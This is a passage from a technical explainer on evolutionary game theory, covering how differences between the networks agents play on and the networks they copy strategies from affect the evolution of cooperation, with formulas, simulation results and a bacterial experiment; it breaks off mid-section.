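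critical ratio = (N − 2)/(Nl/(gh) − 2)

Allen and Nowak prove their condition by a different method, and substituting l/(gh) into it gives the same formula. For a very large population, the formula becomes hg/l. In smaller populations, the critical value of c/b is lower than l/(gh) by about 2/N, which accounts for most of the shift in the 2007 simulations.

If every partner is also a role model, l equals h and the number of partners drops out. Two partners and ten partners then give the same result, because each additional partner provides enough assortment to make up for the additional cost. Only the number of role models and the size of the population matter:

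| Role models (g) | Critical ratio, 100 agents | Critical ratio, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 49 | 26.3 |
| 49 | 2,401 | 54.2 |
| 50 | none | 55.4 |
| 99 | −99 | 123 |

With 100 agents, the ratio rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the number of role models grows. At 49 role models, a cooperator must provide 2,401 times what it gives up. At 50, the denominator is zero, and from then on no positive ratio is enough. The interaction graph therefore stops helping cooperation in the donation game once agents copy from half the population.

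With between 50 and 98 role models, the population is not yet effectively well-mixed, because its critical ratio differs from −99. With 75 role models, for example, the ratio is −147. Selection opposes cooperation in the donation game at both ratios, but σ is slightly higher at −147 than in a well-mixed population. In another game, this difference could change which strategy selection favors.

The cutoff comes from the 2 in the denominator. Selection can favor cooperation only if l/(gh) is greater than 2/N. Here l/(gh) is the probability that a random partner of a random role model is the original agent, and it must be more than twice the probability of drawing that agent at random from the whole population. Equivalently, hg/l must be less than N/2, so a small overlap can also rule out cooperation. With four partners, 20 role models and only one agent in common, hg/l is 80, which is above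 the limit of 50 for a population of 100. Selection then can't favor cooperation at any ratio, even though each agent copies from only a fifth of the population.

### Mostly local, partly pooled

An agent may copy its partners often and strangers rarely. Weights on the replacement graph can represent this difference, which a count of role models leaves out. Suppose each agent spreads a share m of its copying weight evenly over the whole population and divides the rest equally among its k interaction partners. Under death-birth updating, the chance that an agent copies another is proportional to the weight it gives the other times the other's fitness.

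For large populations, Allen and Nowak's condition is that b, multiplied by the probability of returning after a step on each graph, must exceed c. A step on G leads to a partner through the local share with probability 1 − m, and the partner then picks the agent back with probability 1/k. Steps to random members of a large population almost never return. Applied to this case, the condition therefore gives

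critical ratio = k/(1 − m)

With four partners and purely local copying, the ratio is 4. Half-pooled copying doubles it. The example of four partners and 96 other role models, all with equal weight, corresponds to m = 0.96, and the formula again gives 100. In a finite population, steps to random agents do sometimes return, and the earlier formula needs (1 − m)/k + m/(N − 1) in place of l/(gh). For k = 4, the results are:

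| Pooled share (m) | Very large population | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.26 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 69.5 |
| 0.99 | 400 | none |

In a very large population, the interaction graph helps cooperation unless agents always learn from the whole population. It still helps somewhat when agents copy locally only one time in ten, although a cooperator must then provide 40 times what it gives up. With 100 agents, the help ends when about 96% of copying is from the whole population.

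The weights can also matter a lot in animal networks, although here the interaction and replacement graphs are the same. Allen and colleagues examined which individuals spend time together among Grevy's zebras and among Asiatic wild asses. Networks that include every observed association are dense and behave like well-mixed populations. When they gave most of the weight to preferred companions, the same data produced networks that can promote cooperation.

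### Copying neighbors but playing with everyone

The opposite arrangement, in which agents copy locally but play with everyone, does not help cooperators either. In *Evolutionary games on cycles*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) placed agents on a ring where each can copy only its two neighbors but plays with every other agent. A strategy that spreads from one agent then forms an unbroken run, as it does when agents also play on the ring. But cooperators don't benefit from this clustering, because their neighbors are only a tiny fraction of the agents they play with.

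Under weak selection, all three update rules gave the same condition as in a well-mixed population, with σ = (N − 2)/N. The finite-population formula agrees with this result. Because the formula is symmetric in h and g, two role models and N − 1 partners give the same critical ratio, −(N − 1), as two partners and N − 1 role models.

Ohtsuki and Nowak also found that, in a large population, a lone cooperator has more than a 1/N chance of taking over if

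R + 2S > T + 2P

This is the one-third law, already known from well-mixed populations. It applies to games in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, so cooperators do better than defectors only once they are common enough. The condition holds if cooperators do better when they make up one third of the population. At that frequency, a cooperator earns R/3 + 2S/3 on average and a defector earns T/3 + 2P/3. Requiring the first to exceed the second and multiplying both by 3 gives the condition above.

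The fraction comes from how the number of agents using a new strategy changes over time. It starts at one and, under weak selection, rises and falls almost at random. Most new strategies die out early, so selection has many more chances to act when the strategy is rare than when it is common. The number of chances falls linearly as the strategy's share of the population rises from 0 to 1, so the average share over all these chances is one third.

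In the game where agents join a project or work alone, joining gives a higher average payoff once more than 40% of the population joins. Because this threshold is above one third, a lone joiner has less than a 1/N chance of taking over, but still a better chance than a lone solo worker among joiners. If working alone gave a payoff of 1 instead of 2, the threshold would be 20%, and selection would favor joining by both criteria. Both results hold even without structure.

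*Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that the law requires taking the weak-selection limit before the large-population limit. A similar rule may not hold in populations whose size fluctuates.

### Stronger selection and responsive strategies

These results do not automatically extend to strong selection. In an infinitely large population, changing the strength of selection only changes the speed of the process, but *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in finite populations, results for weak selection do not, in general, carry over to strong selection.

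Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas for a large ring, with agents playing and copying on the same ring, show that whether selection favors cooperators can depend on its strength. One example is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 5, S = 1, T = 12 and P = 2. Under weak selection, death-birth updating favors cooperators if 3R + S > T + 3P, but the two sides are 16 and 18, so the condition fails. When fitness equals payoff, the condition is R(R + S) > P(T + P). The two sides are 30 and 28, so selection favors cooperators.

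Stronger selection can also let cooperators and defectors coexist. Wang and colleagues simulated another game on a grid of 10,000 agents, which copied their neighbors by death-birth updating. Under weak selection, the strategies drifted almost at random until one took over. When selection was ten times stronger, both persisted in shifting clusters. Fixation probabilities are less informative in such cases, and exact calculations are feasible only for special structures such as stars.

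The critical ratios in the tables also assume that agents either always cooperate or always defect. But an agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can respond to the partner's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that their conditions apply to spatial structure alone, and that combining spatial structure with reciprocity would make cooperation easier.

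Reciprocity alone can be enough for selection to favor cooperation. Suppose partners play five rounds of the donation game before anyone changes strategy, and the only strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection. Two tit-for-tat players earn 5(b − c) each. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round and then stops cooperating, so the defector gains b only once. Treating the five rounds as a single game, the condition for a large well-mixed population is 5(b − c) − c > b. Selection therefore favors tit-for-tat over defection if b/c is above 1.5, even when agents copy from everyone.

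The outcome is harder to predict if some agents cooperate unconditionally. Allen and Nowak describe simulations of unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players on grids and random regular graphs. Depending on the payoffs and the graph, defectors took over, unconditional cooperators and defectors coexisted without tit-for-tat, or all three strategies survived.

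## How much mismatch cooperation tolerates in simulations

The overlap rule assumes regular graphs and payoffs that barely affect who copies whom. Most simulations with separate interaction and replacement graphs drop at least one of these assumptions. They also start with roughly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, not with a lone cooperator. In most of them, as the rule predicts, cooperation is easier when agents copy their partners, but in a few, learning from a wider group helps cooperation.

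Many of these simulations update strategies by pairwise comparison. An agent compares its payoff with that of a random neighbor on the replacement graph, and the further the neighbor is ahead, the more likely the agent is to adopt its strategy. The two competitors are always direct neighbors on the replacement graph, as they are under birth-death updating. Pairwise comparison therefore never favors cooperation in the donation game under weak selection on a regular graph, however large the overlap. If cooperators survive, the cause is strong selection, unequal numbers of neighbors, or both. The critical ratio hg/l does not apply to these simulations, although their results may still follow the same pattern.

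### Small and large mismatches

In *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) simulated the donation game and the snowdrift game with a cost of 1 and a range of benefits. Each agent had four neighbors, or four on average in networks with hubs. In every step, all agents played with their partners, and then each compared its payoff with that of one random role model. An agent copied its role model only if the role model had earned more, and was more likely to do so when the difference was larger.

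Each run began with random strategies and lasted 11,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues averaged the level of cooperation over the last 1,000 steps of 100 runs with different networks and starting arrangements. Much longer runs gave roughly the same levels.

They made the two graphs differ in two ways:

- Rewiring: they copied a random regular interaction network, deleted a fraction of its edges at random, and added random new ones until every agent again had four neighbors. The result was the learning network. At 25% mismatch, an agent's role models are on average three of its partners and one stranger.
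- Outside learning: they generated a second network independently, to represent teachers, parents and friends. An agent learned from a random partner most of the time, but with some fixed probability it learned from a neighbor on the outside network instead.

Cooperation fell as the mismatch grew in both games and with both methods. A 20% mismatch had only a small effect. In the rewired networks, a large enough mismatch eliminated cooperation in the donation game and kept it from taking over in the snowdrift game.

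The overlap rule also implies that small mismatches hinder cooperation only slightly. With four neighbors on each graph, a 20% mismatch raises hg/l from 4 to 5. The formula gives the same values for rewiring and outside learning, but in the simulations cooperation survived over a wider range of benefits with outside learning. Zhang and colleagues presume this is because agents can still learn from all four partners, whereas rewiring permanently removes some of them as role models.

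Large mismatches may harm cooperation by letting defection into clusters of cooperators. Members of a cluster who learn only from each other have no defector to copy, but if they also learn from outsiders, one of them may switch to defection, exploit its cooperating partners, and become a successful role model for the rest.

### Networks with hubs

Zhang and colleagues separately varied the interaction network and the outside network from which agents could learn, making each either random regular or scale-free (with hubs). A scale-free interaction network raised cooperation a lot in both games, while a scale-free outside network raised it only a little. In the donation game, cooperators could dominate even at a high mismatch when both networks were scale-free, but they never did when both were random regular, even with no mismatch and a high benefit.

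So the shape of the interaction network can matter more than moderate differences between the graphs. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, explain why hubs help cooperation. A hub plays many games, so it can earn a high payoff and many neighbors copy it. If the hub cooperates, this gives it more cooperating partners and raises its payoff, but if it defects, it has fewer cooperators left to exploit and its payoff falls.

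This process works only if the agents that play with the hub also copy it. Wang, Wang and Perc (2014), in *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation*, tested a subtler mismatch. They used scale-free networks of 10,000 agents with four neighbors on average, and varied how strongly hubs connect to other hubs on each graph. Cooperation did worse when the two graphs differed in how strongly their hubs were connected. For example, if hubs play with each other but mostly exchange strategies with poorly connected agents, cooperating hubs may earn more, but they can still pick up defection from those agents.

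The benefit of using the same graph for interaction and replacement depends on the graph. Cooperation also fell when that graph linked hubs to hubs. When hubs were very rarely linked to each other, cooperation fell for most payoffs but survived in slightly harsher prisoner's dilemmas than before.

Allen and colleagues' weak-selection result that a star cannot support cooperation at any ratio seems to conflict with the benefit of hubs. Inaba and Akiyama (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, attribute such differences to how many cooperators the population starts with. A lone cooperator will probably disappear before a cluster forms around it, while a population that is half cooperators already contains cooperating hubs with cooperating partners. The simulations with hubs also use strong selection, which may matter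 just as much.

### When more role models help

In Wu and Wang (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, agents played the donation game on a grid of 200 by 200, each with its four nearest neighbors. Wu and Wang kept these partners fixed and let agents learn from larger areas. They updated strategies either asynchronously, one agent at a time, or synchronously, with all agents changing at once. Their selection probabilities imply the following numbers of role models:

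| Role models | hg/l | Asynchronous updating | Synchronous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Cooperators survive if the cost is low | Same, but the cost must be lower |
| 12 | 12 | Largest gain | Largest gain |
| 24 or 40 | 24 or 40 | Gain only in a narrow range of costs | Smaller gain |
| Everyone | – | Cooperators die out at any cost | Cooperators survive if the cost is very low |

With 12 role models, cooperators could even eliminate defectors when costs were low. Under the hg/l rule, tripling the number of role models should instead triple the critical ratio, making cooperation harder.

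Wu and Wang attribute the difference between their result and that of Ohtsuki and colleagues to their update rule, pairwise comparison, and to strong selection. They leave the exact mechanism to later work. In their model, mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, and an agent would copy a role model that had earned 1 more than it did with a probability above 99.99%. Under weak selection, pairwise comparison puts cooperators at a disadvantage that doesn't depend on the number of role models, so the gain cannot occur.

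The gain also applies to games where the benefit of cooperation is many times its cost. Wu and Wang measure the cost as r = c/(b − c), so b/c is 1 + 1/r. In another set of simulations, they gave agents unequal numbers of role models, and a moderate number again worked best. With one of these learning networks, cooperators dominated at r = 0.012, where the benefit is about 84 times the cost, and defectors dominated at r = 0.028, where it is about 37 times the cost. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, a ratio just above 4 would be enough to favor cooperation on the same grid if agents copied only their partners. Wider learning therefore helps cooperators in a setting that is much less favorable to them to begin with.

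When players learned from the whole population, asynchronous updating eliminated cooperation at every positive cost, as in the exact result for weak selection. With synchronous updating, some cooperators survived at very low costs. Local interaction must still have been helping them, since everybody defects in a large well-mixed population playing this game. Learning from the whole population is therefore proven to remove all the benefit of local interaction under weak selection, but it does not always do so under strong selection.

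Other details of the game can reverse the result. Wu and Wang report that Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004) studied a version in which agents choose how much to invest instead of either cooperating or defecting. The 2004 study found that cooperation on a lattice failed once the sizes of the interaction and learning neighborhoods differed by more than a small amount.

### A recovery as learning becomes global

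Inaba and Akiyama examined the argument in Choi's *Play locally, learn globally* (2008) that cooperation does better when agents interact with their neighbors but learn from a wider group. They used regular, random and scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, with an average of four neighbors per agent. From each network they built an interaction graph and a replacement graph with different reaches. With a reach of two hops, for example, an agent is also connected to its neighbors' neighbors.

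Besides the donation game, the agents played a public goods game, in which each agent forms a group with all its neighbors. An agent with four neighbors plays in five groups, its own and one centered on each neighbor. Cooperators contribute 1, and each group's total is multiplied by a fixed number and divided equally among all its members, including defectors.

Inaba and Akiyama started runs with equal chances of cooperation and defection, ran them for 10,000 generations, and averaged cooperation over the last 1,000 generations of 100 runs. When agents played only with direct neighbors, cooperation in the public goods game fell at first as agents learned from farther away, then partly recovered or at least stopped falling. This happened on all three types of network under death-birth updating and pairwise comparison (which Inaba and Akiyama call imitation).

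Cooperation recovers relative to medium-range learning, but in some of Inaba and Akiyama's examples it was still lower with a reach of six or more hops than when agents copied only direct neighbors. They acknowledge this, but consider even a partial rise an important exception to earlier findings that cooperation falls steadily as the graphs diverge.

### Is it still a dilemma?

The examples of recovery that Inaba and Akiyama present use a multiplier of 5. In a group of n agents, a contributor gets back 5/n of what it puts in:

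| Group size | Contributor's own return on 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.1 |

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph*, note that a public goods game stops being a social dilemma when the multiplier exceeds the number of players, because contributors then get back more than they put in. Every agent on the regular network plays in groups of five, so at a multiplier of 5 a contributor gets back exactly what it put in. Inaba and Akiyama write that defection always has a higher payoff than cooperation in a single game, but at this setting the two payoffs are equal.

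On the random and scale-free networks, agents gain by contributing in small groups and lose by contributing in large ones, but these gains and losses cancel on average. If all members of a group contribute, together they get back 5 from their own contributions, whatever the group's size. Agents have four neighbors on average, so the average group has five members, and the members of a group together also put in 5 on average.

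This makes the recovery much less surprising. If agents on the regular network copy from the whole population, a cooperator should have about as many cooperating partners as a defector. Since contributing doesn't lower a cooperator's own payoff, the two earn nearly the same, and chance largely determines which strategy takes over. A substantial share of runs should therefore end in full cooperation even if the network doesn't favor it.

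The check doesn't rule out a real exception at lower multipliers. Inaba and Akiyama tested values from 2 to 6 and report that the overall patterns generally stayed the same. If cooperation clearly recovered at a multiplier of 2 in groups of at least three, the result would be harder to dismiss, because contributing would always reduce the contributor's own payoff.

### The two-star explanation

To explain the recovery, Inaba and Akiyama built a model of two linked stars, each with one hub and four leaves. All five agents on one star start as cooperators, and all five on the other start as defectors. Agents play public goods games with up to three randomly chosen direct neighbors, and contributions are multiplied by 2. Each agent then picks a random agent, one hop away in one version of the model and two hops away in the other, and copies its strategy if that agent earned more.

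After about four generations with one-hop learning, 56% of agents cooperated on average. With two-hop learning, each agent had a 62–67% chance of cooperating. With one-hop learning, leaves on the defecting star can copy only their own hub, but with two-hop learning they can also copy the cooperating hub on the other star. Cooperation falls among the leaves that started as cooperators, but rises more among those that started as defectors.

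This model shows how wider learning can spread cooperation that already succeeds elsewhere. But a leaf's own group has only two members, so a multiplier of 2 again returns its full contribution. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff only in the groups centered on hubs. The model also starts with all cooperators together on one star, whereas the larger simulations start with strategies placed at random. Inaba and Akiyama call their explanation an initial hypothesis and say they cannot claim that the same mechanism produces the recovery in the larger networks.

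### Playing more widely than learning

Inaba and Akiyama found another exception in the donation game. When agents learned only from direct neighbors but played over two hops, cooperation was much higher than with one-hop play, then fell again at longer distances. They do not know the mechanism, but the effect occurred on scale-free networks under death-birth updating and on all three network types under pairwise comparison. Their examples use a benefit of only 1.1 times the cost, far below any critical ratio in the overlap rule.

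The examples set the selection parameter to 0.01, which makes selection very strong under pairwise comparison because Inaba and Akiyama divide the payoff difference by this parameter. A role model that earned just 0.05 more would be copied with a probability above 99%. Under death-birth updating, the same value reduces the effect of each payoff, but selection can still be strong for hubs because they add up payoffs from many games. A defecting hub with 200 cooperating partners would earn 220 and have a fitness of 3.19, compared with 0.99 for an agent that earned nothing.

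The wider literature mostly supports playing with and copying the same partners. According to Inaba and Akiyama, Su, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial reciprocity in the evolution of cooperation*, reached this conclusion for weighted networks that change over time. But in their public goods games, cooperation benefited from choosing the same partners for both while the structures of the two networks differed. Two networks can therefore match in structure or in partners, and only the match in partners corresponds to the overlap l.

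### Copying within groups

In many public goods models, the two graphs differ even though the model starts from a single network. An agent joins the groups centered on its neighbors, so it also plays with its neighbors' neighbors, but it usually copies only its direct neighbors. Peña and Rochat compared this standard arrangement with one in which agents can copy anyone in their groups.

On rings, copying all group partners helped cooperation slightly. On scale-free networks it reduced cooperation enough to cancel any advantage from hubs. A star graph illustrates why. Its leaves normally copy only the hub, but they all take part in the hub's game, so copying group partners lets every leaf copy every other. A cooperating leaf then has to compete with defecting leaves, and the hub has less influence. Cooperation partly recovered on scale-free networks when agents copied some partners more often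 than others, especially those they met in small groups, which restored some of the hubs' central role.

More recent work uses hypergraphs, in which one edge can connect a whole group. In these models, agents copy only members of their own groups. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, compared five rules for choosing whom to copy in public goods games under weak selection. Cooperation did best when agents chose a group according to its average fitness and then copied a random member. Choosing a random group and comparing individuals within it never favored cooperation while the game was a dilemma. Cooperation was easier when groups shared more members.

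Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, offer a simple way to compare such rules. An agent samples some of its groups, consults the same number of peers in each, and copies one of these peers with a probability proportional to fitness. What matters is "information diversity", the probability that two randomly chosen peers among those consulted come from different groups. When every agent belongs to six groups of four, their formula gives these critical multipliers for the public goods game:

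| Groups sampled | Peers per group | Information diversity | Critical multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.37 |

If all the peers come from one group, cooperation succeeds only when the multiplier exceeds the group size, at which point the game is no longer a dilemma. A cooperator's contribution to that group helps its rivals as much as it helps the other members. If the peers come from different groups, the cooperator competes with an agent that gets less of this help. Death-birth updating gives cooperators the same advantage on ordinary networks.

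An agent that consults two peers from different groups already gets the maximum diversity, and consulting more does not improve the result. If the agent also considers keeping its own strategy, diversity falls and cooperation becomes harder. Lin and colleagues prove that higher diversity favors cooperation in any multiplayer social dilemma when all agents belong to the same number of groups and all groups are the same size. In their simulations, the same pattern held in less regular populations, including one based on US Senate committees.

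In the multiplayer snowdrift game, low diversity could raise the critical value above that of an unstructured population, so structure can make cooperation harder and removing it can help. Every peer is still a partner in some group, however, so diversity does not mean learning from strangers. Lin and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect that learning from everyone would have the same benefit.

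### Contradictions and cases outside the rule

None of these simulations contradicts the overlap rule itself. To do so, a simulation would have to use death-birth or imitation updating, weak selection, and large regular graphs with few neighbors, and still find that the donation game's critical ratio falls when agents gain role models who are not partners. Wu and Wang use pairwise comparison and strong selection. Inaba and Akiyama's recovery occurs in a different game, which is not a dilemma on the regular network at the setting shown. Their donation-game exception under death-birth updating is closer, but it occurs on networks with hubs, whose payoffs can make selection strong. Starting from a mixed population would not by itself explain a contradiction, because on large regular graphs the rule gives the same critical ratio from any starting proportion.

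Wu and Wang's result contradicts the broader claim that any mismatch between the graphs makes cooperation harder. So does Peña and Rochat's finding that agents on scale-free networks cooperated more when they copied only some of the agents they played with. Both effects come from separating the interaction and replacement graphs, but the ratio hg/l does not account for the hubs or strong selection that produce them.

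## Where copies land: competition, placement and inherited partners

A replacement graph determines both which strategies compete for an agent's place and where copies of the winning strategy end up. Either can change without the other. Suppose the worker who picks up her habits from other offices copies a star employee on another floor. Competition was wide, because anyone in the company could have been her role model. But she uses the new habits at her own desk, where her four colleagues may not share them. If she had also transferred to the star's team, competition would have been just as wide, but the copy would have landed beside the original.

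Under weak selection, a network stops helping cooperators when agents keep their partners but can copy anyone, because copies of a cooperator's strategy end up among agents that cooperator doesn't interact with. Wider competition is not the cause, since cooperators do better competing with distant agents than with the neighbors they help.

### When help and competition cancel

Biologists met this problem in animals and plants whose offspring stay close to home. Under Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. If offspring rarely move far, neighbors tend to be relatives, which by itself favors altruism. But the extra offspring produced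 by helping also stay close, where they compete with the helper's own.

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how the two effects balance. In the simplest version of the model, females reproduce asexually on a very large number of patches:

1. Each patch has N breeding females. An altruist pays c and creates a total benefit b, which all N females share equally, including the altruist.
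2. Each female has many offspring, more if her payoff is higher, and then dies.
3. A share s of the offspring stay on the patch. The rest move to distant patches.
4. Residents and immigrants on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

Let R be the altruist's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. Her act reduces her own offspring by c and adds b offspring related to her by R, so its effect before competition is bR − c. But the patch now produces b − c more offspring, and a share s of these stay and displace others. A share s of those displaced were also born on the patch and are related to the altruist by R. Competition therefore reduces the effect by s²(b − c)R.

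R also depends on s. Two offspring from one patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. If they don't, they are related only if both mothers were born on that patch, which has probability s². So

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × s²R

Putting this into the total makes s and R drop out, and altruism spreads only if

b/N > c

Since b/N is the altruist's own share of the benefit, the act must pay for itself. Taylor's formulas give the following values for four females per patch, b = 3 and c = 1:

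| Share staying (s) | Relatedness (R) | Help minus cost | Lost to competition | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.03 | −0.12 |

The net effect, which includes competition, is negative in every row and would be exactly zero in each if b were 4. If the competition column were left out, altruism would appear to do very well when nine in ten offspring stay.

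Taylor followed up a simulation by Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin (1992), in which females on a grid helped their neighbors and had offspring that dispersed locally. In that simulation too, altruism did no better than in a fully mixed population, however far the offspring moved.

*Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, a companion paper by Taylor, extends the result to one breeder per site and almost any pattern of dispersal. Taylor distinguishes genetic closeness, which favors helping a neighbor, from competitive closeness, which opposes it. When sites are identical and the number of places is fixed, any benefit an individual gives others drops out of the calculation, however closely related they are. Sending offspring farther away doesn't change this, because it reduces competition between relatives and relatedness between neighbors by matching amounts.

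Room to grow changes the outcome, because if a site is more likely to be occupied when more offspring compete for it, some of the extra offspring displace nobody. Taylor notes that such growth can't last in any one place, so altruists would have to keep reaching new places with room.

The timing of help also matters. Suppose each of the four females on a patch has five offspring, who help each other just before they disperse. The condition is still b/4 > c, but twenty individuals now share the benefit, so a helper needs to get back only a fifth of what it gives up. Its relatives are nearby when it helps, and many of them leave before they compete.

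Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that the cancellation is not exact even in the standard model of patches that exchange migrants. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) keeps Hamilton's rule but measures relatedness against the local competitors instead of the whole population. A neighbor then counts as unrelated if it is no more closely related to the helper than the local competitors are.

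### Why death-birth updating is different

Clustering gives cooperators no net benefit in Taylor's model but helps them under death-birth updating. The results differ because of how many steps apart relatives are and how many steps apart competitors are.

In Taylor's model, a new generation replaces every breeder at once. Whether two breeders are related depends on where their parents lived, and tracing each breeder back to its parent takes one dispersal step. Two breeders' offspring compete if they disperse to the same place, which also takes one step each. Relatedness and competition both involve two steps, so they balance.

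When agents update one at a time, only the most recently changed agent has to be traced back, which takes one step. Help now cancels if competitors are also one step apart, but not if they are two steps apart.

*Social evolution in structured populations* (Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli, 2014) builds a general model around this point, with an interaction graph and a dispersal graph, which is a weighted replacement graph. Payoffs can affect both survival and reproduction. Under death-birth updating, an agent that survives better harms those one step away who could have taken its place, while an agent that reproduces better harms its usual competitors, who are two steps away.

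Let b₁ and c₁ be the benefits and costs that affect survival, and b₂ and c₂ those that affect reproduction. For the donation game on regular graphs that look the same from every position, Débarre and colleagues' result becomes

b₂ × (Nl/(gh) − 2) − b₁ > c₁ × (N − 1) + c₂ × (N − 2)

if no agent plays with itself or fills its own vacancy. The overlap l multiplies only b₂. If all payoffs affect reproduction, this is the finite-population formula from earlier, with its limit of hg/l. If all payoffs affect survival, h, g and l disappear and cooperators are at the same disadvantage as in a well-mixed population. Copies land in the same places either way, since the dispersal graph hasn't changed. Only the distance between competitors has.

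Under birth-death updating the two effects swap places, so benefits to survival can favor cooperation and benefits to reproduction can't.

The model also covers groups whose members share the benefit, as in Taylor's patches. In a large population divided into groups of three, where 10% of offspring leave their group, b must exceed 3c if payoffs affect survival under death-birth updating, which is Taylor's condition again. If payoffs affect reproduction, b must exceed only about 2.05c, so selection can favor a cooperator who gets back little more than two thirds of its cost.

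Débarre and colleagues assume weak selection and a fixed population size. Their formula therefore does not cover populations with room to grow.

### Separating the two in bacteria

Relatedness and local competition usually rise together in nature because both increase when offspring stay close. In 2004, researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath varied them separately in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

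The ordinary strain releases pyoverdin, a green substance that captures iron. Cells need iron to grow, and any cell nearby can use what the pyoverdin captures, so producing it helps the neighbors but burdens the producer. A mutant strain produces none but grows well on what others release. Its colonies are white, so cooperators and cheaters are easy to count.

Each population lived in 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. In the high-relatedness treatments, one clone started each tube, so a tube contained only cooperators or only cheaters. In the low-relatedness treatments, two clones started each tube. The bacteria grew for 24 hours, or about seven generations, before the researchers used them to start new tubes.

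The researchers varied competition at this transfer. For global competition, they mixed the contents of all the tubes and picked colonies at random, so a tube with more growth contributed more colonies. For local competition, they took the same number of colonies from every tube, so a tube gained nothing by growing well. The design creates the following incentives:

| | Global competition | Local competition |
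|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube | Tubes of cooperators grow more and contribute more | No tube can gain on another, and no tube contains both strains |
| Two clones per tube | Cheaters gain within mixed tubes, but tubes that happen to contain only cooperators contribute more | Cheaters gain within mixed tubes, and productive tubes gain nothing |

The researchers ran four populations per treatment through six transfers, or about 42 generations. Cooperators did better with high relatedness and with global competition (p < 0.0001 for both). Relatedness mattered less when competition was local (p = 0.019). Relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the final share of cooperators. Cooperators became significantly more common in one treatment and cheaters in two, while the fourth showed no significant change.

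So population-wide competition can favor cooperation if a strategy's copies stay together long enough to help each other. In this experiment, a cell's descendants shared a tube for about seven generations before they competed with the rest of the population. A developer who tested whole teams of trained agents and copied the best teams intact would create a similar arrangement.

### Taking over the role model's partners

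In some models, cooperation evolves even though anyone can copy anyone, because the copier also takes on its role model's partners. For example, a trader might copy a successful trader's way of dealing and also move to that trader's market.

Antal and colleagues introduced one such model in 2009, and Nowak and colleagues review it. Each agent has a phenotype, a visible trait such as size or appearance, and plays only with agents that share it. Offspring inherit both strategy and phenotype, apart from occasional mutations. A successful cooperator's copies therefore land among other copies, even if they replace agents from anywhere in the population.

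Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, extend the idea to two traits at once. Each trait defines its own layer of interactions, and an agent can cooperate to a different degree on each layer. A step in the model works as follows:

1. On each layer, every agent plays with all the agents that share its phenotype there, and with nobody else.
2. The agent's payoffs from both layers are added up and converted into fitness.
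3. One agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
4. Its offspring replaces an agent drawn at random from the whole population.
5. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy with probability 1 − u, and its phenotype on each layer with probability 1 − v. Otherwise it gets one at random.

If we read the model as learning, then in step 4 a random agent copies a successful role model from anywhere. But in step 5 the agent also takes on the role model's phenotype, and with it the role model's partners.

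Chen and colleagues state their results using the scaled mutation rates μ = Nu and ν = Nv. For example, ν = 1 means an average of one phenotype mutation on a layer for every N copying events. Selection favors cooperation on a layer if the long-run average probability of cooperating there is above one half.

Under weak selection the condition has the form σR + S > T + σP. When strategy mutations are very rare, μ is close to zero and the structure coefficient for a layer with r possible phenotypes is

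σ = (ν + 1)[r(2ν + 3) + ν(ν + 2)] / ((ν + 3)[r + ν(ν + 2)])

For five phenotypes and ν = 1, this is 2 × 28/(4 × 8), or 1.75. In the donation game, the condition is the same as b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), so the critical ratio is 2.75/0.75, or about 3.67. Chen and colleagues' direct formula for the donation game gives the same number:

critical ratio = (ν + 2)/(r − 1) + (r/(r − 1)) × (ν² + 3ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 2))

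With these values, it is 3/4 + 5/4 × 7/3 = 3.67.

This number comes from the average time back to a common source for two agents' strategies. The unit is the average for two random agents. For two agents with the same phenotype, the average is only 0.67, because many such pairs got both strategy and phenotype from the same recent source. Between one of these partners and a third agent drawn at random, it is 0.92. This is below 1 because the calculation counts each agent once per partner, which gives more weight to agents in large groups, and these groups often grew from one recent source. As in the formula for fixed graphs, the critical ratio is the longer time divided by the difference between the two: 0.92/(0.92 − 0.67), or 3.67 using the unrounded times.

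How reliably copies inherit their phenotype makes a large difference. With very rare strategy mutations, the formula gives these critical ratios:

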